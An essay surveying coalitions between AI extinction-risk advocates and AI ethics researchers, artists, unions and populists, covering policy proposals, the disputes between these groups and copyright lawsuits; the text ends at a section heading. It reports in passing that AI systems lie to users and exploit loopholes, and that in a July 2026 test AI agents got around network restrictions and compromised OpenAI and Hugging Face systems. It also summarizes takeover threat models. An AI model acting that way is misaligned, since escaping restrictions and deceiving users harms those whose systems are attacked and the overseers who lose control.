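# Coalitions between AI extinction-risk advocates and other movements critical of AI

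## The groups and what each wants from AI policy

Since 2023, people who want to stop advanced AI from wiping out humanity have campaigned beside people who oppose AI because of lost jobs, copied work, harm to children, electricity bills or the power of a handful of companies. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a split between opponents of AI who fear for human survival and those who dismiss that fear as industry hype. Both groups join the same marches and support the same bills. When about 400 people marched past AI companies' offices in San Francisco on July 11, 2026, the organizers had one demand, a conditional pause in the development of the most capable models. The marchers also complained of rents, job cuts and environmental harm, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). Someone who thinks the companies exaggerate what they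 are building may still want them to build less of it, but disagreements arise when the allies have to decide what to limit and by how much.

*Extinction-risk advocates* are people and groups whose main aim is to prevent advanced AI from killing or permanently disempowering humanity. *AI-skeptic movements* oppose AI or want to restrict it, mainly for other reasons. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that train them. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

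### Why extinction-risk advocates single out a few systems

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the argument. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger. A modern AI's behavior depends on its weights, hundreds of billions of numbers or more that are set by a training process rather than written by engineers. Nobody can reliably identify a model's goals from its weights or give it a chosen goal. These systems nonetheless pursue goals over increasingly long tasks, and they sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Once AI can do AI research, each advance could speed up the next until, within months or a few years, some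 system is far more capable than any human. If its goals leave no place for human survival, it might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of doing something else.

The whole case depends on the claim that developers will not solve alignment (giving AI goals compatible with human interests) in time, which Scher and colleagues admit they do not fully defend. They reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Estimates of that size are common, though they are only opinions. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms humans at every task. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters and policy researchers, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 30%, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」*. The loss of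 control that Scher and colleagues describe became less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents in an internal test got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of the software platform Hugging Face, according to Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

According to this argument, the danger comes from general AI systems at or beyond the frontier, and many who accept it are enthusiastic about other kinds of AI. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* credits specialized AI with boosting science, medicine and growth. PauseAI (2024) exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition used to diagnose cancer, from its proposed pause.

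Proposals usually draw the line by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train a model. *Taking control* (2023) proposed to prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, regulate a band below that, and leave alone everything lower, which is most AI development. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and require nothing below that. Other proposals are much looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals whose prohibitions begin anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

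That is a thousandfold range, and where the limit falls within it determines how few the "few systems" are. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that were only near the frontier in 2025, each took four to five times as much computation to train as their limit allows. Their agreement would also restrict some research and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, about $500,000 worth, outside monitored facilities. Existing AI would stay in use. They concede that the world would miss out on beneficial capabilities and that industry and financial markets would bear costs.

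### Specialists, prohibitionists and pause activists

Extinction-risk advocates agree more on the danger than on what to ask for or whom to ask. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an inside game, in which policy specialists take jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks and push for testing and transparency rules. Only a handful of advocacy organizations do this work in Washington, according to Leicht's *The Flood*, which also describes the kind of trade it involves. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would turn the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into national ones, and in return industry would get *preemption*, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

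In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The Decoder points out that the signatories are asking for the ability to slow development, not for a halt. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state frontier-AI laws went a little further, calling on the companies to set up a mutual pacing framework immediately in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026).

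MIRI and the campaign group ControlAI want a prohibition on superintelligence. ControlAI lobbies legislators one at a time. More than 100 UK parliamentarians support its statement, and it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff in the United States. ControlAI's leader, Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the extinction threat, and insists that a ban is "not about AI in general". *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay in Persuasion that makes ControlAI's case, argues that no technical method is in sight for controlling AI vastly smarter than people, so slowing the race would not change the outcome.

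Pause activists use public protests to call for a *pause*, a halt to training more capable frontier AI, usually conditional on others halting too or on proof of safety. PauseAI wants one until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Its American branch told Transformer that it welcomes anyone worried about AI for any reason, provided they accept its solutions. Its British branch marched through London with other grassroots groups in February 2026, according to PauseAI (2026). Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, held marches in San Francisco with a single demand, that the head of every major AI company commit to pausing if all the others credibly do. Trazzi told Understanding AI that he wanted a request company employees could support, rather than the largest possible anti-AI protest. This approach attracted at least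 one marcher, the novelist Robin Sloan, who would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, according to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026).

The wings' demands overlap. MIRI's prohibition would last only until superintelligence can be built safely, which makes it a very long pause. By November 2026, Trazzi's group was asking for a US–China treaty to ban superintelligence, according to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*. PauseAI lists a ban on training with copyrighted material among measures that "effectively slow down" AI. That ban would affect many harmless systems, and PauseAI favors it partly because it would delay the dangerous ones.

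### The AI-skeptic movements

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI is already causing, such as biased facial recognition and hiring software, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, is the best known. Some of these researchers see talk of superintelligence as a distraction from those harms.

Artists and copyright holders object that companies train models on their work without consent or payment. Performers and writers also have unions, whose 2023 Hollywood strikes won actors control over digital replicas of themselves and barred studios from replacing writers with generative AI. Other unions tend to see AI as the latest automation and surveillance technology and fight it contract by contract. The labor journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, would probably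 have no clear answer if asked what AI policy to adopt. But building-trades unions want the data centers because they provide construction work.

Child-safety groups worry about chatbots that expose teenagers to inappropriate content or worsen their mental health. Opponents of data centers usually organize around one site. In Howell Township, Michigan, over a hundred people spoke against a project in September 2025, and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. Understanding AI considers complaints about water greatly exaggerated and complaints about electricity better founded.

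Left populists ask who controls AI and who profits from it. According to Gage's *The AI Factions*, some treat surveillance and job loss both as real harms and as a way to organize people around demands about wealth and power. Right populists share the left's suspicion of big technology companies and also worry about families and local communities. Their remedies are sometimes vague, especially on jobs, as The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* concedes.

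The last column below is an inference, based on the remedy alone, about whether the remedy would slow frontier training. It doesn't show whether the group behind the remedy wants that.

| Group | Main complaint | Preferred remedy | Would it restrain frontier training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy specialists | Capabilities outrun control | Testing, transparency, coordinated pacing | Pacing would; testing and transparency need not |
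| MIRI, ControlAI | Superintelligence could end humanity | International prohibition | Yes, directly |
| PauseAI, Stop the AI Race | The same, plus a race no company will leave alone | Conditional halt to training more capable models | Yes, directly |
| AI ethics researchers | Bias, surveillance and exploitation now | Accountability for systems in use | Mostly no |
| Artists and copyright holders | Training on their work without permission | Consent and compensation | Perhaps, if many refuse or prices are high |
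| Unions | Job loss, monitoring at work | Contract limits on employers' use of AI | Hardly |
| Child-safety groups | Harm to minors from chatbots | Duties of care, age checks | No |
| Data-center opponents | Water, electricity bills, land | Local refusals and moratoriums | Only if builders run out of other sites |
| Left populists | Concentrated wealth and power | Data-center moratorium, antitrust, taxes on AI use; for some, a superintelligence ban | The ban would; a moratorium might; the rest need not |
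| Right populists | Jobs, unaccountable elites, children | Limits on minors' chatbots and on data centers; for some, slower development | Slower development would; chatbot limits would not |

### Two maps and where they blur

Others group these people differently. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute, lists six factions as of November 2026: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists, who shape the text of bills. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, from September, describes camps including accelerationists and the tech right, the populist right, "safetyists", effective altruists (who try to do the most good they can, increasingly by reducing existential risks) and AI ethics.

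The radio guide separates safetyists, who research and campaign, from effective altruists, who mostly provide funding. Yet it places Yudkowsky, a campaigner, with the effective altruists, alongside Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier company Anthropic. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* classes both men as doomers. Gage uses a single AI Safety faction, which avoids having to sort people between safetyists and effective altruists but groups MIRI with the Anthropic-funded political network. Gage reports that these two sides fight over whether Anthropic is a hypocrite or the best hope. Gage also warns that the "pro-safety" label in trackers of 2026 election spending includes AI Populists, who think the problem is control of the technology rather than the technology itself.

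Politicians are the hardest to place in these groups. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, belongs with the populist right in either grouping, but he told Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026) that "we are summoning the demon", a warning about AI itself rather than electricity bills. Senator Bernie Sanders, clearly a left populist, announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence outright.

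### Kinds of restriction, kinds of coalition

A *targeted restriction* covers only systems or activities that people think could cause catastrophe, such as MIRI's limit on large training runs. A *general restriction* slows or limits AI broadly, whether or not the systems it covers could cause catastrophe. The data-center moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 is general, although *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presented it as a pause for the safety of humanity. Broad wording can make a targeted restriction more general. As summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the superintelligence ban covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. A regulator could apply that wording to models already on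 sale, whereas MIRI's definition requires AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

A *narrow coalition* asks only for the prevention of extinction-level risk and takes no position on other AI issues. The October 2025 statement against superintelligence brought together Bannon and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, on that basis, and its organizer, the Future of Life Institute, said it wanted controllable AI tools rather than a general slowdown. A *broad coalition* also takes up its members' other demands. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, planned for October 20, 2026, brought together Stop the AI Race, a nurses' union, the consumer group Public Citizen and environmental organizations in one appeal about careers, backyards, privacy and survival. Broad coalitions often practice *bundling*, which means putting several demands in one package that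 supporters must accept whole, as in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The founders risk *movement capture*, in which the priorities of newer or larger groups displace the original aim.

In *tactical convergence*, groups push for the same measure for different reasons and without an agreement, so they need no coalition. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after opposition from Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the left and Bannon and Josh Hawley on the right. Gage calls them a horseshoe coalition but describes no common program.

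*A guide to the AI tribes*, by Justen, explains that people who give great weight to the long-run future put extinction first because it would destroy everything good that might have followed. The same concern gives them a reason to care how broadly AI is restricted, since limits on a few systems preserve most of AI's benefits, while limits on the whole technology delay or forfeit many of them.

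## AI ethics researchers: the quarrel over extinction risk and attempts to end it

When extinction-risk advocates made a mass appeal to the public in March 2023, the AI ethics researchers whose work they cited disowned it within days, and some were still attacking the idea of extinction risk in 2026. The two groups look like obvious allies, since ethics researchers distrust the big AI companies at least as much as extinction-risk advocates do and were warning about large language models before most people had heard of them.

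### The pause letter and the reply

Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly, but expressly did not ask for a pause in AI development in general. The letter raised the prospect of nonhuman minds replacing people, but also of propaganda and the automation of even fulfilling jobs. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

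Its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, among other works, as evidence that AI poses profound risks. The linguist Emily Bender wrote the 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and another colleague. "Stochastic parrot" is their term for a language model. Bender explained on KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that the phrase was meant to make vivid that such a model repeatedly picks a likely next word and has nothing it wants to communicate.

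The paper's authors did not welcome the citation. Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no clear meaning and that the letter set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Musk's foundation was a major donor. In a joint reply published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023), the authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They blamed longtermism, the view that gives great weight to the very long-run future, for drawing attention to imaginary digital minds and away from the workers companies exploit, the data they take and the power they accumulate. They also argued that talk of powerful minds makes a program seem responsible for what its builders did. They wanted laws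 that force companies to disclose their training data and model architectures and to answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for people already affected by AI, such as gig workers, artists and migrants who face automated border controls.

They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which was not quite fair, since it called for legal liability when AI causes harm, outside audits, and institutions to cope with economic disruption. But it offered nothing to artists whose work the companies had taken or to the traumatized workers who filter models' outputs, and its main demand, a pause, would not have helped them either. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) confirmed that the pause would leave products already on the market alone and would bind only "a very small pool of actors". Extinction-risk advocates see this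 narrow scope as the proposal's great merit, but for critics of existing products it means that the proposal does not address their complaint.

In the same FAQ, the institute responded to the charge of hype. It assumed that AI able to compete with the best humans at almost any task was possible and might come soon, but admitted that this could be wrong. It also pointed out that current systems could already mislead people or help design weapons. It listed discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power as harms it took seriously, and mentioned its support for the EU's AI Act.

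### The case against an alliance

In 2023, Nature's editors made the best-known version of the argument that extinction risk is a distraction, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a Washington Post article a week later called existential risk from AI purely hypothetical. If attention is scarce, the time legislators spend on extinction leaves them less for problems such as biased hiring software.

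A harsher charge is that extinction talk helps the companies, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and powerful products attract investors. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an attempt to calm the quarrel, concedes much of this, accepting that such talk helps companies recruit, raise money and steer regulation, and that well-meaning academics can end up serving corporate interests. Bender was still making the point in May 2026, telling the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

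Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, co-authors of *The AI Con*, go further. On KQED, Bender argued that *doomers*, who expect AI to kill everyone, and *boosters*, who expect it to solve every problem, both believe that AI is real, coming soon and impossible to stop, and differ only about how it ends. Someone who accepts that picture will argue about how to steer the technology and never ask whether it works or whether anyone should build it. In a passage of the book that Eye magazine quotes, they add that people worried about humanity's future ought to be working to cut carbon emissions. Instead, the two see a rush toward ever larger models that use ever more energy.

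This fits the heads of AI companies, who warn of extinction and keep building AI, but it fits the people described in the previous section rather badly. MIRI and PauseAI want the rush toward larger models to end, and people don't campaign for a treaty against something they believe nobody can stop. Hanna said on KQED that people working on alignment are often inside the industry and not against building AI. That was true of many of them, but it leaves out the part of the movement that an ethics researcher would most plausibly join.

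Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make an argument that also applies to the campaigners. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of futurist movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the paper that DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, they argue that these beliefs motivate much of the race to build AI as capable as humans, and they trace the beliefs back to eugenics. Torres draws a political conclusion from this, which the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects but describes fairly in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). By his account, Torres thinks that even people who now call for a slowdown come from the same intellectual tradition as those who want to speed up, and that they will join the race toward superintelligence once they believe alignment is solved.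 Torres regards that race as a Western, colonial project that can bring nothing good.

The genealogy is the weak part of the argument, because tracing an idea to disreputable origins does not show that it is false. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, doubts that the label is informative. Häggström also points out that Gebru and Torres cut short a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer. Hinton had called the replacement of humanity by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias. In the fourteen words they left out, he acknowledged that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention.

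But Torres's prediction about what the allies will eventually want holds up better. The pause letter described a flourishing future with AI, and even MIRI intends its prohibition to be temporary. An ethics researcher who objects to superintelligence on any terms would be helping people who, in many cases, hope to have it one day. Häggström grants that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic give this suspicion some support, because they endorsed a statement on extinction risk and then raced ahead. Still, the disagreement would become pressing only after someone had solved alignment, and until then both sides could oppose the same training runs.

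### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge that talk of extinction risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and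 how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly did not fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harms than the control group did. In the third, meant partly as a replication, that effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple hypotheses. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

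One result, from the second experiment, did suggest distraction. The existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect narrowly missed significance after correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi's summary, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, is more careful than their title. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post from the extinction-risk side, cites the paper as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but three experiments with mixed results cannot support so strong a conclusion.

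A more important limitation is that the published test had people rate each danger separately, so they could give two dangers nine out of ten. A committee chair with one free hearing slot, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to trade one off against the other. Reading five headlines is also unlike living through months of news coverage. The study is decent evidence that extinction stories don't make the public indifferent to bias or job loss, but ethics researchers were often complaining about the officials and funders who decide what gets done.

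There is little evidence about them. Häggström cites a comparison of attention and resources before and after the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the release of GPT-4 filled the news. AI ethics gained substantially over the rest of that year, but interest in everything to do with AI was rising, and nobody knows how much more the field might have gained without the talk of extinction. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points to $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to safety research focused on alignment, a large sum in either field. AI ethics lost money only if the donors would otherwise have paid for research on bias, and donors who give to prevent extinction might well have chosen pandemics instead. Real competition is more likely over government research budgets, but whether it is happening there seems to be an open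 question.

### A shared battle with the companies

Supporters of an alliance think that the two groups have been arguing about the wrong thing. Their case concerns power, and it goes roughly like this:

1. AI does harm because people choose to build it and to deploy it. None of this is inevitable.
2. A few companies make the choices that matter most, with little oversight from anyone else.
3. The same recklessness at these companies produces both kinds of harm, whether the victim is a job applicant whom a biased program rejects or everyone alive.
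4. Stronger checks on the companies would therefore reduce both.
5. Neither group can win such checks alone, so they should campaign together and leave open which harm is worse.

Much of this is right. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, companies have fired people for raising concerns about algorithmic harm, and some of those companies now invest heavily in alignment. A system also doesn't have to be clever to be dangerous, since an unreliable program with a role in nuclear command could kill as many people as a brilliant one. Supporters of the argument add that fairly small coalitions have held back other technologies, such as solar geoengineering and, in some regions, genetically modified crops.

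The first problem is the claim that both harms have the same source. A welfare office can ruin lives with a crude scoring program bought from a small vendor, even if OpenAI has no part in it. A publicly owned laboratory with excellent oversight could still build a superintelligence whose goals nobody knew how to set. Accountability would make it easier to stop such a project, but it doesn't solve alignment. Agreeing to disagree about which harm is worse is also hard, because the size of a danger determines how much anyone should give up to avoid it. If AI is a mediocre product with some nasty side effects, rules against the side effects are enough, and the benefits may well outweigh the remaining harm. Hardly anyone would accept a worldwide halt to frontier training on those grounds.

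Legal liability for developers serves both sides, and both asked for something like it in March 2023. It would compensate people injured by faulty systems and make careless releases expensive. Against extinction it would work only as a deterrent, because no one would survive to sue. Independent audits could also serve both sides, though ethics researchers would want auditors to look for discrimination, while extinction-risk advocates would want them to look for deception or the ability to build weapons.

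A cap on training compute serves only extinction-risk advocates. The facial recognition and hiring systems that ethics researchers worry about need far less computation than the proposed limits, so a cap wouldn't affect them. Mandatory bias tests for hiring software would serve only the ethics researchers, because they would leave the largest training runs untouched. The allies might even clash over disclosure. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors want companies to disclose model architectures, which could help competitors build frontier systems, while MIRI's proposed agreement would restrict some AI research to stop that kind of progress from spreading.

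It is fair to say that AI ethics researchers and extinction-risk advocates are fighting the same battle over liability, and perhaps over audits, but not over the measure that most of those advocates care about most.

### Attempts at peace

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* is mainly about manners and stereotypes. Its authors report that ethics researchers had heard extinction-risk advocates dismiss their work as dumb or less serious, while the advocates had heard their own work called a fetish or a religion. People concerned about alignment would go to ethics conferences and ask researchers directly why they rejected the risk. This was normal conversation in the alignment community, but the ethics researchers felt interrogated. The authors argue that there are many more than two camps, and warn that sorting people into two can turn a disagreement into the kind of tribal conflict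 that damaged the response to climate change and Covid-19. They recommend joint workshops and informal meetings, several of which took place in 2023. Because the subject was so sensitive, they withheld some of their references and thanked none of their advisers by name.

They also report what a truce might require. Some ethics researchers would like extinction-risk advocates to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the danger is real. This concession seems easy to make, because it doesn't require advocates to give up any belief about AI. Those who want to ban superintelligence also have good reason to point out that a company's warnings can serve as advertising.

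Häggström wants AI ethicists to unite with extinction-risk advocates against a third camp, the *accelerationists*, who think that regulation is the real danger. But in a public debate in June 2023, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts among the ethicists, sided with the accelerationist Yann LeCun against Bengio and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, on whether AI poses an existential risk. Häggström also thinks most of the hostility comes from the ethicists. He found many of them telling the other side to be quiet and very few examples of the reverse.

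Häggström's best advice is that his own side should stop appealing to the trillions of people who might live in the far future, since the prospect of everyone now alive being killed within years is reason enough to act. That would remove one of the complaints in the 2023 reply. The rest of the essay is less likely to win over an ethics researcher. Häggström says openly that his heart is with AI safety, spends the longest part of the essay arguing that the risk is real, and then offers psychological explanations for why ethicists fail to see it. He suggests that they may have repeated jokes about the Terminator films until they believed them, or that their politics may make it hard to imagine a disaster that strikes the privileged and the marginalized alike. He labels these explanations speculative, but they are still an odd thing to include in a proposal for an alliance.

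Organizations in the AI ethics tradition have mostly looked for allies elsewhere, despite sharing an opponent with extinction-risk advocates. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, published *Artificial Power*, which accepts nearly every premise of the shared-battle argument. It treats the industry's course as a choice, describes its domination by a handful of firms, and calls for binding rules at every stage of an AI system's life. But it counts "artificial general intelligence" among the myths that the companies use to shut down criticism, and objects to attention wasted on the moral puzzles of hypothetical worlds. It looks instead to unions, economic populists and people fighting data centers as allies. Before the 2026 AI summit in India, the institute helped run a series of interviews, including *Frugal AI*, that featured Gebru and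 looked for people-centered alternatives to the usual talk about AI.

### Powerful or overhyped?

A disagreement about the technology divides the groups more than manners or intellectual ancestry do. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* identifies the main difference as how likely each side thinks AI is to escape human control. One side expects that developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future.

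This factual disagreement is harder for allies to set aside than many others because each side's most persuasive arguments undermine the other's. Extinction-risk advocates persuade people by describing what the newest models can do, which Bender and Hanna would call free publicity for the companies. An ethics researcher who convinces a senator that chatbots are fancy autocomplete also gives the senator a reason to ignore extinction risk.

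"Overhyped" covers several claims, and some have held up better than others. Companies can exaggerate what a product will do for a school or a hospital and still be building something dangerous. It has become much harder to maintain that these systems only produce plausible text and so cannot threaten anyone by themselves. The AI agents that got out of an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 compromised systems at Hugging Face, which was Margaret Mitchell's employer when she criticized the pause letter. Whether the agents understood anything mattered little to the people who had to repair the damage. Bender has not conceded the larger point. In "Resistance Isn't Denialism", published in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 in January 2026, Bender accused AI boosters of trying to erase the work of people who resist AI.

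AI Now's report offers a more promising basis for a coalition. In it, AI Now argues that the industry's course is bad for the public whether or not the technology works well. Someone who believes that can march against the companies with someone who thinks the technology works far too well, though they would have to avoid discussing their reasons for marching.

In March 2026, while presenting his data-center bill, Senator Bernie Sanders listed human survival among the things AI could affect. The labor journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that such comments were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Some on the left think tech companies overstate how fast AI is improving. Sanders later hosted a panel with Tegmark on the existential threat of AI. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) presented the panel as the latest stop on a "descent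 into doomerism".

Sanders defended the superintelligence ban in September by arguing that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future of humanity, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). This version of the shared-battle argument gives the labor left a familiar opponent, but people who think superintelligence is a sales pitch would still have to support a law against it.

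## Artists, copyright holders and unions as allies

Illustrators and newspapers can sue AI companies without having an opinion on superintelligence. Hollywood's actors and screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and they didn't need to take a position on whether it might kill everyone. Some extinction-risk advocates think disputes like these could slow dangerous AI anyway, so the allies would avoid the argument about hype that divides extinction-risk advocates from AI ethics researchers.

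### The case for restricting inputs

*What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that groups with very different worldviews could, with difficulty, pause AI indefinitely by acting in parallel. They would restrict four things that companies need to scale AI up: data to train on, work for the system to take over, uses for its output, and hardware. The writer had expected the answer to be laws against dangerous kinds of AI, but found that other groups were already restricting AI in their own ways. Creators and privacy campaigners can sue over data. Unions can negotiate contracts that stop employers from forcing workers to use AI, and auditors could block unsafe products if they were given the power. The post asks readers to fund the lawsuits and help unions get publicity.

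Under this plan, the groups can cooperate on tactics without agreeing on a program. The plan also needs no new law, at least at first. A cap on training compute has to pass a legislature, where lobbyists can weaken it, while a copyright suit relies on existing law. Politics can still enter the litigation, though. In September 2026, the US Department of Justice sided with OpenAI against the New York Times in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026).

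Supporters of these alliances sometimes compare them to a fight over a coal plant, in which villagers want to save their view and environmentalists want to cut carbon emissions. The environmentalists, they argue, would be foolish not to help the villagers sue over planning permission. This is a good argument if the villagers want no plant, but if the developer can satisfy them with a row of trees, the environmentalists will have helped win the trees without stopping the plant. The case for an alliance therefore depends largely on whether creators and workers want AI stopped or want better terms.

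The post's own long-term goals go much further than either. Machines could take in data from people, or from the places they are in, only with their free consent. A machine could learn only one job, and only if the workers agreed. It could act where people live only if local humans had tested it and were steering it, and its hardware could have only enough capacity to process the data people had selected for a specific use. The one-job rule would outlaw every general-purpose chatbot on the market, and the consent rule, read literally, would outlaw speed cameras. An extinction-risk advocate who wanted a limit on the few largest training runs would get far broader restrictions.

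### From a lawsuit to a slower frontier

People have pushed this approach hardest in copyright. It works only if copyright owners sue and win a judgment or settlement, the outcome makes training more expensive, and the added expense delays frontier models.

*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counted 138 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States by August 29, 2026. The biggest proceeding combines claims by the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties.

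American law makes copyright suits against AI developers harder to win by allowing some copying without permission as *fair use*. The argument in these cases is mostly about whether training puts a work to a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) describes two rulings from the same week of June 2025, both of which favored the developers on training. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, though its downloading of pirated copies was not. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued it had no meaningful evidence that AI would flood the market for their books. But he added that such copying will often be illegal, and that companies will generally need to pay.

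Copyright owners won the first appellate ruling on AI training on September 29, 2026. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had no right to train its legal search engine on the case summaries in Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. It is an odd victory from the point of view of extinction risk, because ROSS's product was narrow and harmless. The program found passages in court opinions but could not write a sentence of its own, and the judges said that this set it apart from generative AI. ROSS no longer operates, according to the Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

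The ruling may still matter to frontier companies, because the court counted damage to a developing market for training data as a harm to Thomson Reuters. It is quite possible that a publisher will win against one of these companies. The newspapers suing OpenAI have the kind of evidence that Chhabria found missing. Their filings quote OpenAI's head of ChatGPT as writing that the company's products are "largely substitutive" and an existential threat to publishers, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. Microsoft's data, reported in Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, showed that people clicked through to the Times and the Daily News 83 to 93% less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing searches. In a separate case over song lyrics, a California judge called Anthropic's fair-use arguments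 "slippery", as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports, though a hearing on October 21 ended without a ruling. The Justice Department's filing supports the companies but does not bind the court, and a 2025 Copyright Office report was more cautious, finding that some training is fair use and some is not.

Any help from copyright lawsuits would probably come late. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and more than six years later a trial on damages is still to come. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, when GPT-4 was the model people worried about, and the losing side can appeal the Manhattan court's decision. OpenAI has kept training larger models in the meantime. Many extinction-risk advocates expect dangerous AI within a few years, so they can't count on a process this slow.

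### What $1.5 billion cost Anthropic

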